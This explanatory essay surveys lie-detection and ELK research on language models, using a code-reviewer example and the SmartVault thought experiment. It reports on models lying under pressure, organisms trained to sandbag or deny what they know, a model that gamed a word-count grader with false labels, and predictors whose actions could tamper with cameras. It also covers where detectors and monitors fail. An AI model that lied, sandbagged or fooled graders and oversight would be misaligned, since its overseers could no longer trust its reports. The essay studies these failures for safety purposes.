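# Why lie detection and eliciting latent knowledge presuppose a hidden true belief

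## What do lying, honesty and latent knowledge mean for an AI?

Lie detection and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) are two areas of AI safety research that deal with the gap between what an AI system tells people and what it knows. Lie detection researchers try to catch a model (a trained AI system, most often a large language model like those behind chatbots and coding assistants) stating something it believes to be false. ELK researchers try to get a model to report what it knows about matters its overseers cannot observe.

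Lie detection and eliciting latent knowledge both assume that the model knows the truth but the person asking doesn't get it. This is the case for many false answers, but a model may also have its facts wrong or never have had them, and then there is no hidden truth to detect or elicit. An overseer who reads only the answer cannot tell these cases apart. Distinguishing them requires some vocabulary, most of which is older than AI.

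### Belief

A model's belief is what it treats as true. Evidence for a belief can come from the model's answers and actions across contexts, or from its internal states. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working version of this idea to test whether models lie under pressure. In its example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will say so when asked directly, and will also give directions to Paris when a traveller in the south of France asks the way to the capital.

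To find a model's belief, they asked it the same question three times with no pressure to lie, and for yes-or-no questions they added two indirect ones. Where the answers conflicted, or the model did not know, they recorded "no belief" and did not count the model's statement under pressure as a lie. Philosophers dispute whether AI models have beliefs at all, but on any view that lets a model know some things and not others, it may not know the truth that researchers are trying to get from it.

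### Lying and deception

No definition of lying is universally accepted. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives a traditional one with four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

On the traditional definition, a true statement can be a lie. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta wants to mislead his interrogators about where his comrade Gris is hiding. He believes that Gris is with his cousins, but tells them that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris turns out to be there, so Ibbieta's statement was true, but he still lied. Conversely, if George says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, he is not lying even if the enemy has none.

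Philosophers disagree most about the fourth condition, the intention to deceive. Suppose a frightened witness gives false testimony to avoid being killed, and does not expect or intend anyone in the courtroom to believe it. On the traditional definition, the witness is not lying. Many philosophers think the witness is lying, and conclude that lying does not require an intention to deceive. AI researchers disagree about this too. Ren and colleagues include the intention in their definition, though they build it into their test scenarios and do not check for it separately. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines lying more simply as making a false statement while believing it to be false.

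This disagreement matters less for detection than it might seem, because both versions require the speaker to believe that the statement is false. Some philosophers loosen even that requirement, and count an unqualified assertion as a lie if the speaker merely does not believe it to be true. But definitions of lying usually do require the speaker to believe the statement is false, and lie detectors rely on that requirement.

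Deception differs from lying. Deceiving someone is traditionally defined as intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A failed attempt is therefore not deception, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Deception also doesn't require a false statement. An AI system could truthfully report that a program passed all its tests in order to make someone think the program works, while knowing that the tests skip the broken part. Looser definitions don't require the deceiver to have any beliefs. For instance, *Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper on governing what AI systems assert, uses "lies" in quotation marks for falsehoods that some process actively selects for.

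Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues worked out a formal definition of intentional deception for AI agents, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate with a small game. It defines belief by behaviour alone. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. One agent then deceives another about a proposition when three things hold:

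- the first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision
- the second agent has a false belief about the proposition
- the first agent does not believe the proposition.

In the game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and an opponent sees this and decides whether to attack. The opponent scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 if the opponent does not attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

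In the stable outcome, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 1 if it retreats, because retreating suits it but draws an attack, and 2 if it defends. Since the opponent always sees a defence, it scores 0.9 on average by holding off and 0.1 by attacking, so it holds off.

When the signaller is weak, all three conditions hold. The opponent acts as if it had observed strength, and would have attacked had it observed weakness, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, and it defends to prevent the attack. If the opponent were certain to hold off anyway, a weak signaller would retreat and collect 3.

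The last condition requires only that the signaller lack the false belief, whereas the traditional definition requires the signaller to know or believe that the proposition is false. A signaller that defends regardless of its type does not act on its type, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about whether it is strong or weak.

### Honesty, truthfulness and accuracy

A model is honest when it says what it believes, and truthful when it says what is true, whatever it believes. Its accuracy is the extent to which its beliefs, rather than its statements, match the facts.

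Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give honesty and truthfulness a mathematical form. Take a question about some quantity Y, such as whether the sun was shining yesterday. The answer y is truthful if Y = y in the real world. It is honest if y is the model's best guess, meaning that for every other possible answer y′,

P(Y = y | what the model observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the model observes),

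where the probabilities come from the model's own picture of the world. The real world appears in the definition of truthfulness and the model's picture of it in the definition of honesty, so the two can come apart. Their example is a football referee who must rely on linesmen to say whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. On the occasion when they are wrong and the referee repeats their call, the referee is honest and not truthful.

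Ren and colleagues point out that developers often treat a high score on a test of factual correctness as a sign of honesty, although a model can score higher simply by knowing more. They measured accuracy and honesty separately on 27 models available by early 2025. Accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of about 0.87, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (about −0.60). They attribute differences in honesty largely to design decisions and later training. Whatever the cause, the results show that greater accuracy can come with less honesty.

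The following table crosses the truth of a statement with the model's belief about it.

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model believes it | Honest and truthful | Honest mistake (George on the weapons) |
| The model believes it is false | Lie that happens to be true (Ibbieta on the cemetery) | Ordinary lie |
| The model has no belief either way | Lucky guess | Error with no belief behind it |

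Checking the facts can show whether a statement is true, which determines its column, but finding its row takes separate evidence about whether the model believes it.

### Lie detectors and latent knowledge

A lie detector is any method that judges whether a model's statement contradicts what the model believes. Some methods read the model's written reasoning, while others look at its internal activity or its answers to follow-up questions. Developers and regulators could use a reliable detector to audit a model before release, monitor it in use, or investigate after something has gone wrong. To illustrate the difficulty, Cooney and colleagues describe a model that researchers have trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the words as a reflex, with nothing inside it that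 marks them as false. They concluded in June 2026 that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

ELK aims for a model that gives the hidden information when someone asks for it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, introduced the problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A plan that looks successful on camera might involve tampering with the camera. They asked how to train the AI's prediction model to report what it knows about events off screen. On their account, a wrong answer counts as a failure of ELK only if the model knows the answer is wrong.

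"Latent" here means hidden from the person who asks. Friedl and colleagues describe two ways an AI system could know more than that person. It may have more data, as the astronomer Johann Galle did when he observed Neptune through a telescope in September 1846. Others had only inferred the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Or the system may interpret the same data better. For example, a drone can stream its laser-scanner readings to a human operator who sees every point but can't tell what shape they form, while the drone's software can.

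In both cases the system has the answer. More recent work starts from the same assumption. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to make use of latent knowledge, describes the hypothesis that a model has internal features that track the truth while its outputs fit what the evaluator can currently observe. The evaluator is the person or system whose judgement of outputs developers use to train or approve the model. Within the same model, the hypothesis may hold for some questions but not others.

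### An example: the AI code reviewer

In this invented example, a software company uses an AI model to review changes to its code. The model approves 1,000 changes, and with each approval it writes that the change is safe to release. This is true for 960 of them, but the other 40 each contain a serious flaw.

In 10 of the 40, the flaw is *known*, meaning that the model knows of it. For example, it may have noticed that the change removes a check on who may read customer records. If someone asked about that check in another setting, the model would describe the problem correctly.

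In another 10, the flaw was *derivable*, meaning that the model could have worked out that there was a flaw by combining facts from the files it read, but did not. One file shows that a function sometimes returns an empty result, and another shows the new code using that result as if it were never empty.

The remaining 20 flaws are *absent*, meaning that the model has no information that bears on them. The new code fails only on a particular server, whose settings appear neither in the files the model read nor in anything it learned in training.

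The company's overseer sees 40 approvals with the same wording and an equally confident tone. The overseer can't tell from the text which flaw the model noticed and which it had no means of noticing.

Friedl and colleagues draw a related distinction with a second referee, whose linesmen are always right but who ignores their reports because he wrongly thinks someone has bribed them. This referee received the relevant information and still missed the truth, so his case resembles a derivable flaw. The referee with the mistaken linesmen was not in a position to know, so his case resembles an absent flaw. The match is not exact, because the suspicious referee has a false picture of the situation, whereas the code reviewer may have an accurate picture and fail to draw a conclusion from it. Friedl and colleagues exclude that kind of failure by assuming that every agent makes the best possible use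 of its picture of the world.

The boundaries are also not fixed. Some conclusions are one step away from what a model has already noted, while others would take hours of analysis, and how much work still counts as "could have worked it out" is a matter of judgement. Absence depends on what information the model has at the time. If the company gave the reviewer the server's settings, some of the 20 absent flaws would become derivable, and the model might notice others at once.

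Both research programmes were built for cases like the 10 known flaws. In those cases the approval is a lie, so a lie detector has a contradiction to find, and the model knows something the overseer doesn't, so an ELK method has something to elicit. In the other 30 cases the approval is also false, but the model does not believe that the change is flawed. Making the model honest would not prevent those approvals. Only 40 of the 1,000 changes have a serious flaw, so a reviewer that has noticed nothing wrong with a change will usually be correct if it guesses that the change is safe, and it is being honest when it reports that guess.

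## What does a lie detector assume about the model's beliefs?

Researchers need examples of lies to train and test a lie detector. To label a statement as a lie, they must first decide that the model believed it was false. So when researchers choose and label their examples, before the detector runs, they already assume that the model knows the truth.

### How MASK decides that a model has lied

Researchers who build lie detectors have borrowed examples and a labelling method from MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples is about a fact with a definite value, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. For instance, the prompt may cast the model as the spokesperson for a well-known family and include a question from a member of the public about a relative's criminal conviction.

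Separately, the researchers ask the model neutral questions about the same fact. A second model reads all the replies and extracts the value that each one commits to. This gives a statement S, made under pressure, and a belief B, taken from the neutral questions. There are four possible outcomes:

- S and B match, and the model was honest
- S and B differ, and the model lied
- the model avoided committing itself under pressure, and was evasive
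- the neutral answers conflicted or the model did not know, and it had no belief.

The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of all examples on which the model lied. The total includes examples on which the model has no belief, but these never count as lies, so each raises the score as much as an honest answer does.

MASK's honesty score can make an ignorant model look honest because it counts every example without a lie. Llama 3.2 1B lied on 13.1% of examples, so it scores 86.9%. Grok 2, a much larger model, lied on 63.0% and scores 37.0%. But the two models openly stated what they believed about equally often, on 13.9% and 14.2% of examples respectively. On the remaining 73%, Llama was evasive or had no consistent belief. Its beliefs were accurate on only 23.0% of examples, compared with 72.5% for Grok 2. Both models are old, but MASK calculates the score the same way for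 any model.

Ren and colleagues noticed this problem and repeated their analysis without the no-belief cases. Models trained with more computation still tended to be less honest, but the correlation was weaker. It disappeared on a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in at least one of ten attempts at the same prompt. Some of the apparent decline in honesty therefore came from larger models having more beliefs to contradict.

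MASK sets aside cases where the model has no belief, but it still assumes that the model holds the same belief under pressure as it does when asked neutral questions. For one of its six kinds of example, the researchers ask no neutral questions. The prompt supplies the relevant facts, and the researchers assume that the model believes them.

### How the detectors work

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors, two of which are activation probes. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each word or fragment of a word. A probe is a small classifier trained to sort these activations into two groups, here honest and lying. The Apollo probe, named after the safety lab Apollo Research, is trained on factual statements that follow an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. To judge an answer, it scores each fragment and averages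 the scores.

The Did-You-Lie probe adds a follow-up question about whether the model lied in its last message. The researchers first have the model name the country a famous city is in, under instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stand by the lie. They then ask the follow-up question and train the probe on the activations where the model answers yes or no.

The third detector follows every answer with the same 50 yes-or-no questions, which are unrelated to the original answer. A simple classifier then uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" on each question to try to separate lies from honest answers.

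The fourth is a chain-of-thought judge. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model (GPT-5.5 Pro in this study) reads the reasoning and the answer, but not the system prompt, which would contain any instruction to lie. It rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the first model lied, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

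### The step that assumes a belief

Cooney and colleagues filtered the training data for the two detectors that use follow-up questions. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt, which they took as evidence that the model believes the correct answer. They describe no such filter for the Apollo probe's training data, and the judge needs no training data. But they tested all four detectors on Varied Deception, a set of trivia questions that they had filtered the same way.

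Other researchers do much the same. Liars' Bench is a collection of model replies labelled as honest or as lies. In its simplest setting, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. Under the definition in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes, a model can also count as believing a statement if it does well on training text that it could not predict well without taking the statement as true. For well-known facts, the researchers largely disregard which model they are studying.

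Filtering is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it removes every question whose answer the model does not know. Consider the AI code reviewer from the previous section, which approved 40 flawed changes. If researchers built a test set from those approvals, they would ask the model about each change in a neutral setting and keep only the 10 where it described the flaw. A detector could get all 10 right, and the researchers would still not know how it treats the other 30.

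If a test set contains no honest mistakes, every false answer in it is a lie, and a detector can do well just by spotting false answers. The research group EleutherAI found that this works in practice. In July 2026 it took part in a contest in which 19 teams built lie detectors. Its best detector without access to the suspect model's activations used a small trusted model as a judge. The judge first answered the question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then broke the reply into separate claims and used its own knowledge to assess whether the reply was deceptive.

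This detector reached an average AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.758 for the contest's best baseline. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

EleutherAI then ran an experiment in which the reply contained no evidence. The researchers picked 60 trivia questions that the model Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five, and 60 that it had got wrong five times out of five. They paired every question with the same reply, an apology and a claim not to know the answer. The claim is a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the other 60. Three judge models still distinguished the lies from the true replies with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76. A simpler test, whether a judge could answer the question, predicted the label better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn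 from much of the same text, so the questions one model can answer are a fair guide to the questions another can answer.

A judge that catches lies by having the right answer is useful, but it does not reveal what the suspect believes. In the Google DeepMind paper *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that such a judge is not really a deception detector. Overseers also can't count on the judge having the right answer when the suspect is the more capable model.

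### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues first tested the detectors on prompted lies, which the model tells because of instructions in its prompt. They used 31 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The test set had about 5,000 answers, which the models gave under 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. The detectors did well, and all four did better on more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 with a general index of capability).

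A model that lies because of its training, without being told to, is more worrying. Researchers study this case with model organisms, which are models trained to show a behaviour so that others can test detection methods on them. A model organism is a valid test of a lie detector only if it is lying. Like the model trained to call the sky green, it may instead be sincere or acting on reflex.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the reflex with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play in the garden. The whining gives the owner a false belief, but the dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. Similarly, if developers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, the model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

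Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to be contradicting. In several cases the creators had checked only for the behaviour. One group, which had trained models to underperform on tests ("sandbag") unless the prompt contained a password, wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging."

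Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an older model whose reports about itself are unreliable. Without any special training, it falsely admitted to four hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about them. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

If a model organism has no belief that contradicts its statement, the statement is not a lie. A detector that doesn't flag the statement is correct, and one that flags it has detected something else. This makes earlier results on such organisms, good or bad, hard to interpret.

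Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms, using seven hidden behaviours and two versions of Qwen (they dropped one combination because it did not lie consistently). One behaviour was to treat every user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, the organism reasons that the user is female and uses the feminine forms. When asked directly, it reasons that it knows the user's gender but should deny it, and then does so. Another organism deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions asked in English.

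To check that the models held the belief, the researchers removed any training example in which the model's reasoning showed no clear sign of it. They also gave some of the organisms new tasks where the belief would matter but nobody asked about it. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of these cases on the older Qwen version and 78% on the newer one. In their reasoning on new maths questions, the maths organisms considered underperforming 94% of the time. Even a model that firmly held the belief would score below 100% on the gender tasks, because it could answer some of them acceptably without using it.

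The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that the detector catches and the share of honest answers that it correctly labels as honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it examines | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations at the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
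| Unrelated questions | Yes-or-no probabilities on 50 questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | Written reasoning and answer | 0.95 | 0.82 |

To find out why the scores fell, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the instructions behind the gender organisms, without training the behaviour into it. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still performed at chance, so they fail on this kind of lie whether it is trained or prompted. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so the training itself seems to have caused its drop.

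The judge's score of 0.82 overstates how well it detects lies, because the researchers kept only training examples in which the written reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge reads that same reasoning. It would have much less evidence if a model lied without writing down what it knew. On prompted lies, the judge scored only 0.53 with Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason in writing before it answers.

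*Telling FIBS* (October 2026) is more positive about probes. It reports that they detect sabotage effectively and catch deception that the model does not put into words. Its labels also depend on a rule for deciding what the model believes.

### The circularity of verifying beliefs

The judge's advantage is an instance of a more general problem. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing that a model believes the opposite of what it said is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method can already expose in at least one setting. The tests leave out lies that no current method can expose, which are the ones for which a new detector would be most valuable.

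The researchers tried to limit the problem by using the model's reasoning to verify its belief and running most of the detectors on its final answer. This helps only if a lie that is detectable in one way is no easier to detect in other ways, and they say nobody yet knows whether that is true.

Smith and colleagues considered training a known belief into a model, so that researchers would not have to discover it. They concluded that researchers would still have to use the usual methods to check whether the training had worked, because it sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible. Also training the model to hide the belief would make those checks harder.

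### Prompts that change what a model believes

Even if researchers have established what a model believes, that belief may change with the prompt. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Without that prompt, Gemini identifies itself as Gemini, so under the usual labelling rule it would be lying when it calls itself Qwen.

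The researchers found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim without strong evidence against it or prompts close to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to override a model's training). They think the system prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it was being honest. Gemini may instead have just been following instructions, but a prompt telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

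This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model sustaining a lie would also stick to it. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that questioning a model may be unreliable in this situation. Still, the experiment undermines the inference from "the model said something else in another context" to "the model is lying".

Role-play causes a related difficulty. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether classified documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that they were, but it wrote the scene like fiction, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. When the researchers asked Gemini who was most likely to write prompts like MASK's, it often named AI safety researchers. An actor who speaks a false line is not lying to the audience, and it is unclear whether a model that treats the prompt as a story is lying to anyone.

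A detector must then track either what the model believes or what its character believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this with characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They ran eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing such characters. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, particularly when the researchers compared correct and incorrect answers given under the same character prompt. In an ordinary test set, lies and honest answers tend to come with different kinds of prompt, so a probe can score well by recognising the prompt.

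Labels can also be wrong for simpler reasons. In one part of Liars' Bench, a model counts as lying if it answers a question about hazardous science correctly in a harmless context and incorrectly in a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answer key, and it flagged roughly a third of the questions as wrong or ambiguous. Its judgments also conflicted with 34% of the labels on Llama's supposed lies.

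### Anthropic's lie-detector dataset

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome these problems with more data in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They published their dataset on Anthropic's alignment blog in August 2026. It has about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. As in MASK, they asked a question neutrally, then again under pressure, and looked for a contradiction. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidate lies with full information about the correct answers, and about 25% of the labels changed.

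Many of the changes concerned sycophancy, where a model gives up its answer to agree with the user. Models sometimes change their answers at random, and the original labels had counted these random changes as lies when they moved towards the user's view.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types to answer the question "Did you lie?" about their own transcripts. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types, but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking an untrained model. Training carried over between lies that looked alike. For example, a detector trained on a model's false claims that it could not do one task also worked when a model hid its ability at chess.

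Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations, and in each the model may lack the belief that the label attributes to it. The first is that the model may not know why it gave its answer. In one setting, they showed the model examples in which a star marked the correct option, then put the star on a wrong option. The model chose the starred answer and justified it with plausible facts. They had labelled this as a lie about its reasoning. But if the part of the computation that produced the justification had no access to the star's influence, the model was making up a reason for a choice it could not explain rather than hiding the real reason.

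The second explanation is that some of the lies are reflexes, and the third is that the pressure prompt changed the model's beliefs. A detector trained on such labels can still score well on familiar types of lies, because it can learn to recognize each setting.

They did not test these explanations directly, but one result supports the first. Models judged transcripts better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. If models answered by using private access to their own beliefs, the personal question should have worked at least as well. One large model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no special training. So the failure concerns detectors trained on particular lies, and capable models can often recognise these kinds of lies when asked.

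### Training models to confess

Another approach is to train a model to report its own misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early test of this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, it is asked for a confession, in which it lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the original answer.

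In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes sentences of the wrong length and puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each, which can fool an automatic grader that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model admits that it did not meet the requirement.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect honest confessions to earn more reward than false ones. If an honest attempt at a hard task has a 10% chance of earning the reward and cheating has a 50% chance, training will favour cheating. Suppose the grader of the confession would also accept a false one half the time. An honest confession is still the better choice if the grader accepts it more than half the time, and it probably will, because a model that cheated can show how it did so.

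This argument applies only to misbehaviour the model knows about. If a model makes a mistake without noticing, it has no evidence of the mistake to show the grader, and its honest confession is that everything went well. To check that claim, the grader would have to check the original work.

The results fit this. On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing only 4.4% of the time on average. OpenAI reports that almost all of these misses occurred when the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it did not realise it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues likewise found that a model is less likely to confess when it broke its instructions out of confusion than when it did so intentionally.

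That is good news about honesty, since few of the misses look like attempts to hide something. But the 4.4% comes from tests that provoke misbehaviour, where a model is often aware of what it is doing, so it does not indicate how many unnoticed errors a confession would leave out in ordinary work. If the company in the earlier example asked its code reviewer for confessions, it could hope to learn about the 10 flaws the model knew of, but an honest confession would repeat the model's mistake about the other 30.

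### The weak hope and the strong hope

How much this matters depends on what people want from a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope and a strong hope.

The weak hope is that a detector will be useful as one auditing tool among many, even if it responds to something that merely correlates with lying, such as misbehaviour in general. This answers much of the criticism, because audits are meant to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. Developers could probably also produce a model that has harmful goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them even if it were honest, so auditors need to look for the goals directly anyway. The weak hope also lets researchers avoid the circularity, because they need to show only that a model organism behaves badly and that the detector helps to catch it.

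The strong hope is that a detector will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is less than a 5% chance that the model believes it has a particular harmful goal. A developer could use such a claim to argue for releasing the model.

The argument for pursuing the strong hope is that the most dangerous models may have to know what they are doing. A model may need to be aware of its goal in every conversation to follow a coherent plan across many of them without being caught. If so, it is reasonable to assume for this threat that there is a belief to find. Evidence of that belief would also be more informative than a single bad action, which could be a mistake the model is unlikely to repeat.

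Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods fall well short of the strong hope, but that the weak hope remains plausible. Even on prompted lies, their best detector without access to the model's reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested.

Suppose a detector performed this well on the code reviewer's 1,000 approvals, catching 91% of lies and clearing 91% of honest statements. It would flag about 9 of the 10 lies and about 89 of the 990 honest approvals. Those 990 include the 30 approvals of changes with flaws the model had not noticed. The detector would flag about 3 of these, the same proportion as for changes with nothing wrong.

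The weak hope does not help with those 30 either. A reviewer that sincerely approves a flawed change is not misbehaving, so a detector of general misbehaviour has nothing to detect. A judge that understood the code better than the reviewer might catch some of the flaws, but only by reviewing the code again.

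## What does eliciting latent knowledge assume that the model knows?

Lie detectors and methods for eliciting latent knowledge work only if the model knows the truth. In their 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano and colleagues argued that the model does know it. They also listed what they would accept as evidence that a model knows something, which shows the scope of their argument.

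### The SmartVault

The vault in the thought experiment, the SmartVault, is full of sensors and actuators (devices that act on the world, such as motorised locks). The people watching the diamond on camera don't know how to work the actuators well enough to stop a thief, so they leave that to the AI.

The core of the AI is a predictor, which takes in the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage likely to follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and developers train a model to imitate their judgements. The AI then searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted footage scores well according to this model.

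A long sequence of actions can be too complicated for anyone to follow. It might stop the thief, or it might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the footage would look the same in every case. Extra cameras make such tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them because a sufficiently capable system might find a way around those too.

Their alternative is to ask the predictor what is going on. They picture it working in two stages, first figuring out what will happen and then turning that into footage. Developers add a reporter, a second output that uses the first stage to answer questions in words, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The developers train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes people cannot follow.

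### Two ways for the reporter to answer

This hope could fail even if the predictor understands every scene perfectly. To show how, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor represents the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the footage so far and a sequence of actions, the predictor calculates the probability of each variable's possible values, including for variables the camera cannot show.

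People have a Bayes net of their own, with different variables. Theirs might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

A *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. To report where the diamond is, it searches the points in space until it finds the diamond, then gives the human category for that location. If the diamond is in a robber's pack, it reports that, even if the footage looks reassuring.

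A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. If a fake diamond would fool a person, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, because the developers chose scenes that people understand. The training score therefore gives no reason to prefer the direct translator. If people mislabel some scenes, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

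Christiano and colleagues looked for training methods that would favour the direct translator and found a counterexample to each. In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* groups about 90% of them into families and gives counterexamples.

Two worlds can produce identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds, whereas the direct translator's answers differ. One family of entries therefore rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the worlds a person would think possible, so its answers vary but are unrelated to what happened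 to the diamond.

The exchange assumes that the predictor's internal state differs between the two worlds. If the state is the same in both, the direct translator gives the same answer in both, and in one of them that answer is wrong. Training the reporter better would not help, because the predictor's state does not contain the information needed to tell the two worlds apart.

### What counts as knowing

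Christiano and colleagues build this limit into their definition of success. A solution must produce a model that runs about as fast as the original, does its original job about as well, and never gives an answer when it unambiguously "knows" a better one. A model that gives a false answer because it has no better one can still meet this standard.

Under this definition, a critic who wants to defeat a proposed method must describe a case in which the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues think a model is most likely to know this when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but claims that the event did not happen.

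*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives no formal definition of knowledge, and leaves it to human judgement to decide whether a model knew a better answer. But it lists features that together would strongly suggest that the model did. Some of these rule out misunderstanding. The question must be about something definite in the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the better answer must be very different from the one the model gave. The fact must have observable effects that people roughly understand, and the model must understand how people talk about it.

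The other features concern how the model uses the fact. They refer to the training loss, the number that measures how badly a model performs and that training is meant to reduce.

- The fact matters to the loss, so the best output would have been different if the fact had been different.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and the model gets a lower loss because it does.
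- On the input in question, the model's output gets a much lower loss than it would if the answer it gave were the better one, and that same feature is the reason.

The most important requirement is that tracking the fact lowers the loss. Suppose thieves usually come at night. A predictor needs a feature for darkness, because darkness changes the picture, and this feature will be correlated with theft. But the feature lowers the loss by tracking the light, and would do so just as well if thieves came at noon, so the correlation alone does not show that the predictor knows about thefts.

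The requirement about the particular input matters because a model can track something in general and still miss it in one case. For example, a predictor might detect most camera tampering but miss tampering done in a new way.

The AI code reviewer from the earlier example can meet these criteria for the 10 known flaws. It has learned to detect when code lacks an access check, because doing so helped it predict or write code during training, and it detected the missing check in this change. For the 10 derivable flaws, it may have one feature that tracks whether a function can return an empty result and another that tracks how the new code uses the result. No feature tracks the two together, so none tracks the flaw. For the 20 absent flaws, it doesn't even have features that track the separate parts of the flaw.

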